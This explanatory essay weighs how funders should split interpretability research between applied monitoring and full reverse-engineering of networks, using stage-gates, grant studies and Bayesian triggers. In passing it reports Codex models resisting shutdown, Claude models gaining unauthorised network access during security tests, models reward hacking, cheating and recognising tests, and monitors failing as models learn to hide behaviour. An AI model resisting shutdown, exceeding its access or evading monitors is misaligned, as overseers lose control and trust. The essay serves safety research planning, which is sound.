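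One objection is that basic science has heavier tails, meaning that a few unpredictable discoveries account for most of its value. The team thinks this might be true, and its members disagree about how much undirected research the field should do. A commenter on the post went further and argued that nobody can identify the most important breakthroughs by asking in advance what they will be good for. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more incremental work.

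Heavy tails can fit into the formula by raising the multiplier, m. A 1-in-50 chance of a discovery worth 100 ordinary projects adds 2 to m. But a funder would learn very little about such a chance from the first dozen failures, and supporters of almost any research could claim to have one. DeepMind's argument is therefore most convincing for a researcher with no particular reason to expect a reverse-engineering project to succeed, and weaker for one with an unusually promising idea.

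### Comparative advantage and access to models

The formula gives a target for the field but doesn't determine who should do which work. A team has a comparative advantage in an agenda if pursuing it means giving up less work on the other agenda than it would for other teams.

Suppose a company team can produce 4 units of applied work or 2 of reverse-engineering in a year, and a university team can produce 1 of either. If both divide their time equally, they produce 2.5 units of applied work and 1.5 of reverse-engineering. If the university team does only reverse-engineering and the company team spends a quarter of its time on it, they still produce 1.5 units of reverse-engineering, but applied work rises to 3. The company team is better at both, yet the university team should specialise in reverse-engineering because it gives up only 1 unit of applied work for each unit of reverse-engineering,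 while the company team gives up 2.

Such differences arise mainly from access to frontier models. Lindsey's team at Anthropic had only five people when *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* appeared, but it had early access to new models and private records of their training. DeepMind's team has similar access to Google's models. It searched transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro and found that the model showed some awareness of being tested and behaved in stranger ways, such as writing "My trust in reality is fading". An outside group could not have done this search with any amount of funding.

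Even a large company lacks access to the internals of its competitors' models. After DeepMind's study of shutdown resistance, the research group Palisade found that some Codex models, which OpenAI builds for programming, occasionally resisted shutdown even when the prompt gave shutdown absolute precedence. Without access to the models' internals, DeepMind's team could only guess at the reason.

Outsiders can still do pragmatic work on open models. But DeepMind's team holds projects on toy models and very small language models to a higher standard, because those models' quirks may not carry over to frontier systems. A university group that can afford only small models therefore has a stronger case for reverse-engineering, since completely explaining a small model is a result in itself.

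Skills and motivation matter too. DeepMind's team considers interpretability researchers particularly good at manipulating model internals, testing competing explanations and investigating one behaviour in depth, all of which transfer to pragmatic projects. It also acknowledges that people often get much more done when they find the work satisfying, so a leader who moved a committed reverse-engineer to building monitors might lose more than the formula implies.

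### Shared tools and shared weaknesses

Reverse-engineering can be useful before it succeeds, because some of its tools, such as SAEs, also help with applied work. This part of the benefit does not depend on finishing the whole programme, so it should not be multiplied by q. If the tools add 0.2 to the weight of reverse-engineering, its share at q = 0.40 rises from 29% to 38% (0.6/1.6).

The bonus could easily be too large. DeepMind's team expected SAEs to make it easier to steer models against abstract concepts such as awareness of tests, but the SAEs did no better than a pair of prompts. The team also feels that, in its first six months of studying SAEs, it learned little about whether they could make activations interpretable. Tools also pass in the other direction, as when Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to study neurons, so a funder who adds a bonus for one agenda should consider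 whether the other deserves one.

The risk that other methods fail together is a better reason to keep some reverse-engineering in the portfolio. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* points out that many pragmatic approaches to AI safety optimise against a signal of bad behaviour, so they may all fail because models learn to hide that behaviour.

Suppose each of two probes misses a deceptive model 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, both miss it only 4% of the time. If both miss it for the same reason, the second probe adds nothing, and the chance that both miss it stays at 20%. In that case, a method based on reverse-engineering would be a more valuable addition than the second probe even if it missed the model 60% of the time, as long as its misses were independent of the probes' misses. It would cut the chance of a complete miss to 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%.

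That advantage depends on the failures being independent, and training pressure can defeat a partly understood circuit just as it can defeat a probe. The argument supports funding methods that fail for different reasons, and some of those methods will be pragmatic. Black-box tests and probes, for example, may differ more in their weaknesses than two white-box methods from opposite agendas.

### Specialisation between laboratories

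The field can balance the two approaches even if each team specialises in one. Another commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* was glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were taking complementary approaches, and said the whole field would benefit as long as both kept publishing. Specialising can also make teams large enough to be effective, since one group of ten reverse-engineers may achieve more than five groups of two.

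This division of labour is less secure than it looks. Gao's post may not represent OpenAI's interpretability team. No one assigns the laboratories their roles, so several can change direction at once for the same reasons, as DeepMind's team did in 2025 and Lindsey's has done over the past year. Each move may have been sensible given what the other teams were doing, but together they could shift too much of the field's research to one agenda. A funder outside the companies can partly correct for this by supporting whichever agenda the companies have abandoned.

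The commenter's condition about publishing also affects the headcount. If a company keeps its reverse-engineering results secret, its researchers don't reduce the value of adding another reverse-engineer elsewhere, so other funders should leave them out of the total. The same would apply to researchers at an independent laboratory such as Goodfire if a company bought it and stopped it from publishing. Pragmatic work loses less from secrecy when the company doing it also builds the model, because the people who need the result already work there.

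## Setting checkpoints for a research programme

After dividing a budget between the agendas, a funder still has to decide when to stop a particular project. In the running example, the staged plan is worth more than a commitment to all four years only because the funder stops after a failed pilot. To be able to stop then, the funder has to decide what counts as failure before the team has any results to defend.

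### The stage-gate method

Companies that develop new products have used checkpoints of this kind since the 1980s. Robert Cooper, in *The Stage-Gate Model*, divides a project into stages of work. Before each stage, senior managers meet at a "gate" to decide whether to fund that stage. The team brings results the managers specified beforehand, and the managers judge whether the project is ready for the next stage and still worth funding.

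At each gate, the people who decide can continue the project, end it, postpone it because other projects need the same people, or send it back because the team has not delivered what it promised. If they continue it, they commit staff and money to the next stage and set the date of the next gate. Cooper compares the method to five-card stud poker, in which players bet more as they see more cards. The people who decide must control the resources, or a project could pass its gate and then receive no staff or money.

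In *Best Practices in the Idea-to-Launch Process and Its Governance*, Cooper and Edgett (2012) surveyed 211 businesses and found that gate meetings, which are held to decide whether a project continues, produced no decision in about half of the businesses. Among the best performers, 85% had written criteria for ending a project, compared with about a quarter of the worst performers. This is weak evidence that written criteria improve results, because the businesses rated their own performance, only about 27 counted as best performers, and both researchers ran companies that sell advice on the gate process.

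Research also needs different gates from product development. Cooper (2006), in *Managing Technology Development Projects*, argues that companies often mismanage basic research by using the wrong process or unsuitable financial criteria. He recommends a stage-gate process with three stages, four gates and scorecards designed for research, and separate funding for these riskier projects. Cooper and Edgett note that the criteria in such processes tend to be more qualitative, which makes them easier to meet by argument. Interpretability researchers can often set firmer criteria, because they can test an explanation of a network by running experiments on it.

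### DeepMind's two-week limit

Google DeepMind's interpretability team already uses something close to checkpoints. A focused project starts with an overall goal, called a North Star, and a proxy task. The researchers try simple methods on the task before designing new ones.

The two-week limit applies to exploratory projects, which start with a question. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to stop every few days and ask what they have found. After two weeks, they should look for a proxy task that could confirm the finding, ideally with help from someone outside the project. If they can't find one, they may extend the project once, for a fixed period, and should then move on.

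Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin found their task only at the end. They compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back over its work. The base model was also decent at backtracking if someone supplied the "Wait". They guessed that reasoning training had mostly taught the model when to backtrack. To test this, they let the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The test could easily have failed, and people can understand the result without knowing interpretability.

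The team accepts that some research, such as work on new architectures, needs longer than two weeks. Researchers can also stay on a difficult problem for longer by trying a different approach to it every two weeks.

Suppose such a project has built a white-box tool that might help find hidden goals in future models. Its gate could be a test on 20 model organisms that another team has trained to have hidden goals. AI investigators look for the goals, first with the best simple method and then with the new tool, using the same time and computing power for each. The tool passes if it reveals at least five more goals than the simple method. Without the comparison, a tool could pass by finding goals that anyone could have found by talking to the model.

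### Gates for reverse-engineering

The four-year programme in the running example could aim for Gao's milestone, a fully explained model of GPT-1's size. At the final gate, testers could apply full causal scrubbing to the whole model, swapping activations that the explanation treats as equivalent, and allow the model's loss to rise by at most 3.5%. That is the rise expected from halving the training compute, by the rule of thumb used earlier for Goodfire's results (2^0.05 ≈ 1.035).

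The pilot needs an easier test. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* suggests fully understanding models with one layer first, then two, then four. The pilot could use a four-layer language model and apply full causal scrubbing to a sample of its behaviours. Mean ablation would be too easy, because Gao's circuits already pass it, and any pilot, however promising, would fail the strictest tests.

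An outside group should draw the behaviours at random, or the team will naturally choose the ones it can explain. The table sets out this gate and the pragmatic one in full. Its numbers are invented, like the others in the example.

| | Pragmatic project | Reverse-engineering pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the tool reveal hidden goals that cheaper methods miss? | Can the method explain most of what a small language model does? |
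| Measure | Goals found in 20 model organisms that another team built | Full causal scrubbing of 40 randomly drawn behaviours |
| Threshold | At least 5 more goals than the best cheap method | For at least 24 behaviours, the model keeps its usual answer 90% of the time, and outsiders can use the explanation to write inputs that fool it |
| Date | Two weeks after the start, with at most one two-week extension | 31 December 2027, a year after the start, with no extension |
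| Who decides | The team leader, after hearing from a researcher outside the project | The funder's research director, after the outside group has run the tests |
| If it misses | Drop the tool, but keep the problem if there is another approach to try | Publish the results and don't fund the follow-on |

The example assumes that the pilot is quite a good test. It is passed by 86% of the programmes that would eventually succeed (0.100 / 0.116) and only 11% of those that would eventually fail (0.100 / 0.884). A sample of 40 is large enough to give fairly reliable results on the first part of the threshold. A method that can explain half of the model's behaviours would reach 24 by luck about 13% of the time, while one that can explain 70% would reach it about 94% of the time. But nobody has the data to tell whether success with four layers predicts success with GPT-1, so the 86% and 11% are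 only hopeful assumptions.

After a pass, the funder also has to recalculate q, the weighted chance of finishing in time, and check that it is still above 0.24 before funding the follow-on. If q is 0.60, the follow-on is worth its cost whenever its chance of success is above 20% (500 × 0.60 × 0.20 = 60). A funder who decides well will therefore approve many programmes that later fail. For research with a large enough payoff, a 30% success rate would be a good result, although *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World* (Cooper and Zhao, 2026) treats it as a sign of poor decisions that only 30% of the products companies approve for development succeed in the market.

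### Tasks or stricter metrics

The reverse-engineering gate relies mainly on a test of faithfulness, which DeepMind's team would probably dislike. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes judging ambitious work by what it achieves on tasks, because of the team's experience with SAEs in 2024. The team found designs that reduced the approximation error, but could not tell how low the error needed to be or what people could do with an SAE that reached that level. It learned much more from tasks, such as comparing SAEs with ordinary probes.

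Gao thinks imperfect metrics are good enough for now, because capabilities researchers have made very rapid progress even though nobody can define AGI precisely, and they replaced their metrics as they found flaws in them. But when a language model scored better on a flawed benchmark, people could also use it to see whether it had improved. Researchers can't check a more faithful circuit this way unless someone uses it for something.

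Safety tasks would be a poor test of the pilot, though. A four-layer model has no plans to uncover, and prompting it will nearly always take less effort than explaining it. If the pilot had to beat black-box methods, it would fail even if its own method worked perfectly. DeepMind's team also accepts tasks that test only understanding, such as designing inputs that exploit what researchers think they know about a model. The gate therefore requires outsiders to use the explanations to fool the model. To meet this condition, a team needs explanations that are more than formally correct, but it doesn't have to claim any safety benefit.

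Lindsey's team uses tasks mainly as a final check, and its steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows a danger in using them earlier. The researchers began the project out of curiosity and did not set out to make the model blackmail more often. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that aiming for that result would have been a mistake, since a team could reach it simply by making the model worse. The researchers could safely try to suppress test awareness more effectively, but they had to observe the rate of misbehaviour without trying to raise it. A gate should likewise set its threshold on a quantity that researchers can improve without spoiling the experiment.

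For reverse-engineering, Lindsey's practice suggests testing for faithfulness in the pilot and adding safety tasks at the end. If researchers fully explained a GPT-1-sized model and nobody could do anything new with the explanation, DeepMind's standard would be a fair reason not to fund the same work on GPT-2.

### Discoveries that cannot name their use

Some researchers object to asking, at any stage, what a project is for. Richard Ngo, the AI researcher who cited Newton and Darwin in a comment against DeepMind's plan, thinks that reasoning about impact, comparative advantage and payoffs within ten years steers people away from important science, which open-ended curiosity often drives. Ngo also thinks that work on AI safety is reliably beneficial only if it aims at something principled, and that mechanistic interpretability is one of two areas that seem to qualify.

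Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that most progress is incremental. He concludes that people who think incremental approaches can succeed should usually prefer them. He thinks methods such as monitoring the chain of thought could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody can be sure of that beforehand. He also noted that the "engineering" Ngo criticises includes much of what most people call science.

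Shah and Ngo disagree mainly about whether people can make AI much safer without first understanding intelligence deeply. If a team can't say how its work will help, a funder who sides with Shah should worry, but one who sides with Ngo need not. Ngo's examples don't count against every kind of checkpoint, though. Newton could not have listed the uses of mechanics, but he could show that it predicted the motion of the planets. Similarly, to pass a faithfulness test, a team has to show that its explanation is true, but not what it is good for.

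David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory at Northeastern University, answered DeepMind in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) with a story about Galileo's telescope. Around 1600, he writes, craftsmen in Venice were using their skill with glass to make spectacles, which were very practical. In 1609 Galileo ground Venetian glass into lenses for a telescope and showed the Senate ships fifty miles away, and the senators doubled his salary. Galileo then pointed the telescope at the sky, for which there was no practical reason, and found the moons of Jupiter.

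A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, because he had long worked on the major scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and revised the text. The corrected story supports exploration by someone who knows which questions matter, which is close to how DeepMind's team describes Lindsey's group. Galileo's exploration also took few extra resources, because he already had the telescope. One famous success can't show how often curiosity produces nothing useful.

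Another commenter on DeepMind's post proposed a rule that a funder could adopt. A team may go without a proxy task if it can explain both why one would be hard to find and why the research is worth continuing anyway. The commenter considers this a much higher bar than finding a task, because such arguments are difficult to get right and take others a lot of work to check.

### Evidence from failure-tolerant funding

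Two American funders of biology have treated scientists differently enough to allow a comparison. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds individual scientists, usually for five years at a time, and lets them change direction freely. Those who lose their appointment get two more years of funding while they look for other support. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly funds specific projects with promised results, and is less forgiving when they fail.

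Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, who still had to seek NIH grants. HHMI picks people who are already doing unusually well, so a simple comparison would make its funding look more effective than it was. They therefore dropped scientists who had no close match in the other group, leaving 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners. They then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI's choices, and compared how much each group's output changed.

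By this estimate, an HHMI appointment increased a scientist's output of papers by 39% and the number in the most-cited 1% by about 96%. HHMI investigators also published 35% more "flops", papers that ranked below anything they had published before the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues read this as a sign of greater risk-taking, but flops rose by roughly as much as total output, so the share of papers that flopped may not have risen. The two estimates come from different methods, so this comparison is approximate. The papers' keywords are better evidence that HHMI's scientists explored more, because they were newer than the comparison group's and overlapped less with the scientists' own earlier work.

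The timing of the results matters most for setting checkpoints. The two groups did about equally well for three years after the appointments, and HHMI's scientists pulled ahead only after four or five years. A funder that judged the scientists by their third-year output would have seen no benefit from the extra freedom.

HHMI could end appointments at its reviews, but the first review was lenient. It ended 15.5% of appointments, and the second ended 28% of those that remained. A scientist's recent achievements clearly affected the outcome of the second review but not the first. Investigators said that at the first review, the reviewers mainly wanted to see that they had taken on new and uncertain projects.

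There are good reasons not to copy this model directly. HHMI's scientists had more money, and they did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH's. The blog Nintil points out that HHMI's scientists had already published more than twice as many top-1% papers as the comparison group before their appointments, and questions whether any statistical adjustment can remove such a difference. It also disputes that NIH grants typically last three years, since fewer than 10% of the main type are that short. Azoulay and colleagues say it is unclear whether the programme would work on a larger scale, because HHMI accepts only scientists of exceptional promise.

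In a larger study, *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined renewals, NIH's version of a gate. They covered 103,164 grant periods between 1980 and 2015 and measured risk in four ways, such as how far a scientist had moved from earlier work. NIH was 9.5% to 24.4% less likely to renew the riskiest tenth of grants than the safest tenth, depending on the measure. Among the grants that NIH did renew, the riskier ones led to papers that patents cited more often. This suggests that NIH set too high a standard for risky work, although a funder may be right to apply a higher standard to it than to safer work.

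Short timelines limit how much a safety funder can learn from HHMI's success. If the benefits of long, forgiving support take more than four years to appear, they arrive in time only if the deadline is more than four years away. Such deadlines have a weight of 0.40 in the running example with equal leverage. A lenient first gate is also expensive when the follow-on costs six times as much as the pilot.

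HHMI's two years of closing support may be easier to copy. A funder could promise the pilot's staff six months' pay if they miss the threshold. The staff would then have less reason to choose an easy pilot or dispute the result, and the funder could still refuse to pay for the follow-on work.

### How gates fail, and how to notice

People who know the measure can satisfy it without doing what the funder wanted. Cooper and Edgett describe an engineering company that began judging its business units by their revenue from new products. One unit responded by counting "anything requiring an engineering drawing" as new, which covered nearly everything it sold. Cooper and Zhao describe teams that put more work into slides for the gate meeting than into the product.

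A result can pass either model checkpoint without revealing how the model works. Causal scrubbing tests an explanation by swapping activations between texts that the explanation treats as equivalent. If it treats no two texts as equivalent, there is nothing to swap and the model's performance can't fall, so testers have to require that every replacement activation come from a different text. In pragmatic work, DeepMind's team warns that many steering vectors would change how often a model says "I don't know" simply by disrupting the phrase, without revealing anything about what the model knows.

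A funder can look for such loopholes before the project starts by paying someone to try to pass the checkpoint dishonestly. It can also keep a second test hidden from the team. If scores rise on the first test but not on the hidden one, the team has learned to pass the first test without getting better at the underlying problem. These checks matter more when AI agents do the research, since they can try thousands of variations and have sometimes cheated.

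Funders also tend to relax thresholds once the results are in. If a team just misses and everyone likes the work, the funder approves the next stage on condition that the team fixes the problem later. Cooper and Zhao report complaints of a "perpetual-go machine" in software development, where projects keep advancing even after new information has made them less attractive. Yet they also want companies to approve projects unless there is a good reason not to, because AI has made it cheap to build something and learn from it. That approach is sensible for a two-week project, but for the reverse-engineering programme it would come close to committing to the whole programme at the start, which is worth −35.2 at q = 0.60.

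Some changes to the criteria will be legitimate, because metrics sometimes have flaws. The funder can give an outsider a dated copy of the criteria and allow changes only before anyone has seen the results. If someone finds a flaw later, the team can report its score on both the old test and the new one.

The pass rate is another check. The example gives each pilot a 20% chance of passing. At that rate, at least four out of five pilots would pass less than 1% of the time, so if a funder saw this result, either the pilots were better than expected or the standard had slipped. A run of failures is harder to interpret, because ten pilots would all fail about 11% of the time even if the 20% is right.

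A checkpoint can also come too early. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects, and the reviewers advised him to drop the one on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. Azoulay and colleagues recount that he put almost all his effort into that project anyway. By the time the grant came up for renewal in 1984, he had strong evidence, and the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." The work later won him a share of a Nobel prize. Capecchi thought NIH would have ended his funding if the evidence had come after the review.

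The running example shows what an early date can cost. Suppose the funder holds the gate after six months, so the team has spent only 5 units and the rest of the programme would cost 65. If only half of the programmes that would succeed can pass by then, and just as many unsuccessful ones pass as before, the value at q = 0.60 is

500 × 0.60 × 0.058 − 65 × 0.158 − 5 ≈ 2

Here 0.058 is the chance that a programme passes and later succeeds, and 0.158 is the total chance of passing. With the gate after a year, the plan was worth 8. In this case, deciding sooner loses more by stopping good programmes than it saves on bad ones.

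This mistake is the hardest to notice because a stopped project produces no further results. A funder can check whether other teams later succeed with ideas it abandoned. It can also check whether past successes would have passed its checkpoints at the same age. Lindsey's project on the "Assistant" character took a month or two to find anything, so a two-week limit with one two-week extension might well have ended it.

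Early checkpoints may also affect which projects researchers propose. Nintil discusses a mathematical model in which funders get the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and quickly ending those that show no promise. The model treats the supply of projects as fixed, but researchers propose what they expect a funder to support. If they have learned from early checkpoints not to propose slow projects, the funder will receive mostly quick ones, and its checkpoint dates will seem to suit the work.

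## What evidence should change the split

Funders can use checkpoints to judge individual projects, but when dividing a whole budget they should also consider other teams' results, changes in AI models and news about timelines. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both redirected their interpretability teams since 2024, and their reasons are a guide to what should change a funder's mind.

### Google DeepMind's move away from SAEs

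In 2024, Google DeepMind's team hoped that SAEs would let researchers read any activation in a network. A progress update listed the team's two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them.

Nobody has a list of a model's true features to compare with an SAE's, so Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested SAEs indirectly. They reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with ambitious goals, they should already be useful for a task that makes no reference to interpretability. A detector built from a few readable SAE features did worse than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar requests, although the team had expected it to do better by ignoring accidental patterns in its training data.

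Smith and colleagues found this disheartening but would not have changed direction for it alone. Other researchers had also reported negative results for SAEs in probing, steering and unlearning (making a model forget something). The few clear successes mostly involved niche or contrived tasks. Each failure was weak evidence against SAEs, since nobody knew which tasks suited them best. But if SAEs were a big step forward, someone should have found a convincing use by then. In March 2025 the team cut back its SAE research and turned to other topics, including model organisms of deception and models that reason in writing.

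The team also said it might return to the work if a particularly important and tractable research direction emerged or if there were significant progress on the core problems of SAEs. Few teams state such conditions when they drop a line of research. These conditions are vague, though, and two people could easily disagree about whether they had been met.

The broader change took longer. In September 2025, Robert Wiblin introduced an interview with Nanda by saying that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. The team announced its pragmatic approach that December. By then, models had begun to recognise tests and cheat on tasks, and there were better ways to build model organisms, so researchers could learn more from applied projects. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team now thinks the best argument for the new approach is that it seems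 impactful, regardless of how disappointing the old one was.

The SAE results make reverse-engineering look less likely to succeed, while more interesting models make applied work more valuable. A funder who thinks DeepMind gave up on SAEs too early could therefore still accept the second reason for shifting toward applied work.

### Anthropic's turn towards current problems

Anthropic kept the ambitious aim for longer. In 2025, Amodei wrote that working out what models are thinking seemed "a task of overriding importance". The company's interpretability team had mainly been trying to break networks into understandable components and describe how they interact. In an update published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey explained why the team has turned to work likely to help with safety within 18 months.

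Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations, partly because developers may learn less from the written reasoning of newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra.

The evidence for a lasting decline is moderate. It comes from two companies and a few models, and a model that can reason silently may still write down most of its plans. But a developer who waits for certainty will have to build replacement monitors after losing the old ones. That justifies some spending now, even if a funder thinks the decline has only a 50% chance of continuing.

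Incidents are another reason to change the split. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic found three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and later found a fourth among transcripts the scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million (about 2%) for Claude to review, and the review found nothing else as serious.

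A search of this kind can establish what a model did more easily than why, and in these cases much depends on whether the model believed it was in a simulation. Lindsey points out that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which interpretability researchers are well placed to study.

Anthropic's team will continue to do basic research on how models think and how they generalise from training. One study of how models think, the research behind the Jacobian lens, found that Claude can hold a concept in mind on request without writing it down, and can report such concepts when asked. Although this is basic research, anyone designing a monitor for silent reasoning needs to know these findings.

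Less readable reasoning and a backlog of incidents make applied white-box work more valuable, but they don't affect whether researchers could fully explain a network given enough time. A funder who already weights applied work heavily for these reasons shouldn't also lower their estimate of reverse-engineering's chance of success because Anthropic has moved staff away from it.

### OpenAI's interest in neurons

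OpenAI has shown interest in research that supports understanding networks in detail. During its talks with Goodfire, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report, notes that Cammarata had long been pessimistic about such detailed understanding but changed his mind after he took another look at the neuron for cars and cats.

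The talks are weak evidence for the ambitious agenda. OpenAI might want Goodfire's staff or products whether or not Cammarata is right, and some of those products are clearly applied. For example, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* presented probes in September 2026 that detect reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score. Online enthusiasm is even weaker evidence. One researcher called Cammarata's essay a major moment in scientific history before many people could have checked it.

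Tests of neurons on safety tasks are more informative. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models. They also helped show that most of the unlearning methods tested seem to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it.

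In DeepMind's test of SAEs, the trained probe had also outperformed the SAEs. But an SAE takes a lot of training and a model's own neurons need none, so neurons can be worth using even if they are slightly worse detectors. These results should increase interest in neurons as tools. They give less reason to hope for a complete account, because an auditor can use a handful of readable neurons without knowing how the rest of the network works.

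### How far one finding should move the budget

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Here, "the approach scales" means that the programme would pass its pilot:

odds after the finding = odds before × (chance of the finding if the approach scales / chance if it doesn't)

In the running example, the pilot has a 0.2 chance of passing, or odds of 1 to 4. A finding that is four times as likely if the approach scales as if it doesn't makes the odds even, which raises the chance of passing to 0.5. At q = 0.40, a pass leads to a follow-on with a net value of 40, so the plan is worth 40 times the chance of passing, minus 10 for the pilot. The finding raises the plan's value from −2 to 10.

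| How many times likelier the finding is if the approach scales | Pass probability | Value at q = 0.40 | Lowest q at which the pilot is worth funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (a discouraging result) | 0.11 | −5.6 | 0.60 |
| 1 (no information) | 0.20 | −2 | 0.44 |
| 1.33 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 3.3 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.32 |

The decision is close at q = 0.40. The plan would break even after a finding that is only a third more likely if reverse-engineering scales than if it doesn't, so it is important not to exaggerate that ratio. Someone might estimate that readable neurons had an 80% chance of turning up if reverse-engineering scales and a 20% chance if it doesn't, a ratio of four. But a sceptic can believe that the parts of a network are readable while their interactions are hopelessly complicated. If such a sceptic would have given readable neurons a 40% chance even if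 reverse-engineering doesn't scale, the ratio is two and the plan is worth 3.3.

Funders should also give less weight to first results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple methods could match SAEs even on tasks where SAEs had initially looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality datasets. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, an informal account by the researchers, reports that early successes repeatedly fooled them until they tried harder to find a strong alternative, and that they had wanted SAEs to win. If a promising first result appears 80% of the time when a method works and 60% of the time when it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is only 1.33. Comparing a method with a strong baseline often takes weeks, so a funder should usually wait for that comparison before reassigning people for years.

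Several findings together can be strong evidence, but only if they are independent. Suppose each of the four negative results on SAEs (two on probing, one on steering and one on unlearning) was 1.5 times as likely if SAEs were not a breakthrough as if they were. Multiplying the ratios gives about 5. But Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both probing studies, which addressed similar questions. Counting those two as one result lowers the combined ratio to about 3.4.

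### Triggers in both directions

A trigger is an observation, chosen in advance, that would justify moving resources from one agenda to the other. Choosing triggers early makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result or overreact to an exciting one. The table lists the main candidates.

| Trigger | Strength of the evidence | What it would move |
|---|---|---|
| A complete explanation of a small language model passes full causal scrubbing | Strong if outsiders run the test, since current circuits have passed only weaker tests | Money towards reverse-engineering, through a higher pass probability |
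| Well-funded teams fail that test on even smaller models | Moderate, and weaker if they all used the same method | Money towards applied work |
| Monitors stop working on a new generation of models | Weak if retraining repairs them, strong if several different kinds fail and stay broken | Money towards reverse-engineering and towards new kinds of monitor |
| Written reasoning stops revealing what models plan | Strong evidence against relying on the chain of thought, but none in favour of full reverse-engineering | Money from black-box to white-box methods, mostly applied ones |
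| AI agents reliably explain circuits that nobody has published | Strong if swapping supposedly equivalent components confirms the explanations | Money towards reverse-engineering, and within it from staff to computing power |
| Forecasts become longer or shorter | Weak for one group's revision, moderate for a new measurement | Longer forecasts favour reverse-engineering, shorter ones applied work |
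| Governments enforce a pause of several years | Strong once it is binding and verified, weak while it is only a proposal | Money towards reverse-engineering, if research can continue during the pause |

The failure of applied monitors could change the split a great deal. Suppose Goodfire's probes for reward hacking stopped working on the next generation of models. If the company could retrain them in a week, the failure would hardly matter. But if probes, NLAs and lenses all failed and researchers could repair only half of them, applied work might be worth half as much. Its weight in the earlier formula would then fall from 1 to 0.5, and reverse-engineering's share at q = 0.40 would rise from 29% to 44% (0.4/0.9). The plan for the pilot and follow-on would also become worthwhile, because the applied work it displaces would be worth half as much. The plan's value would rise from −2 to 9.

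This failure is easy to miss, because a monitor raises no alerts whether it is broken or the model is behaving well. A funder using the trigger has to pay for tests on each new generation of models, with model organisms that are known to cheat. The monitors could also fail because developers switched to a very different architecture. In that case some reverse-engineering results would lose their value too, and the funder should move less money.

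Reliable agents would affect the split mainly by shortening the reverse-engineering programme. In the example, AI labour raises q from 0.40 to between 0.50 and 0.60. The current evidence falls well short of the trigger, since agents have done best on tiny circuits and on published ones that they may have memorised. Agents reliable enough to meet the trigger would probably speed up applied work too, so a funder who gives reverse-engineering more weight because of cheaper labour should make the same correction for applied work.

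Forecasts change often, so a funder needs a rule for ignoring small revisions. A measurement such as METR's November estimate deserves more weight than a group's announcement that its view has changed. In the example, lowering q from 0.40 to 0.30 after METR's findings would cut reverse-engineering's share from 29% to 23%, but a programme that had already passed its pilot would still be worth continuing.

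Forecasts of later AGI would also persuade some people less than the formula implies. DeepMind's team, for example, would want frequent checks against concrete tasks even if AGI were 20 years away.

Suppose governments paused frontier development for two years, delaying every deadline by two years. The four-year programme would then meet deadlines that would otherwise have fallen between years two and four. With equal leverage, q would rise from 0.40 to 0.60. A long pause would help applied work too, because monitors stay useful for longer when nobody is replacing the models they were built for. The gain for reverse-engineering would also be smaller if the rules restricted the AI agents that researchers use.

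### Why the thresholds for stopping and starting differ

If changing direction cost nothing, a funder could follow every update. But people find other jobs when a team closes, and someone has to recruit and train their successors. Suppose rebuilding the reverse-engineering team would cost 8 units. The staged plan is worth 50q − 22 to a funder who still has the team, so

value after closing the team = 50q − 22 − 8 = 50q − 30

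This is positive only if q is above 0.60, whereas a funder with a team in place needs a q above 0.44. Between those values, the right decision depends on whether the team already exists, an effect economists call hysteresis. At q = 0.50, for example, a funder should run the pilot with an existing team but should not assemble a team to run it.

Ignoring the gap is expensive when forecasts swing back and forth. Suppose q falls from 0.50 to 0.40 and returns to 0.50 a year later. A funder who used 0.44 as the threshold for both closing and rebuilding the team would do both, spending 8 to run a pilot worth 3.

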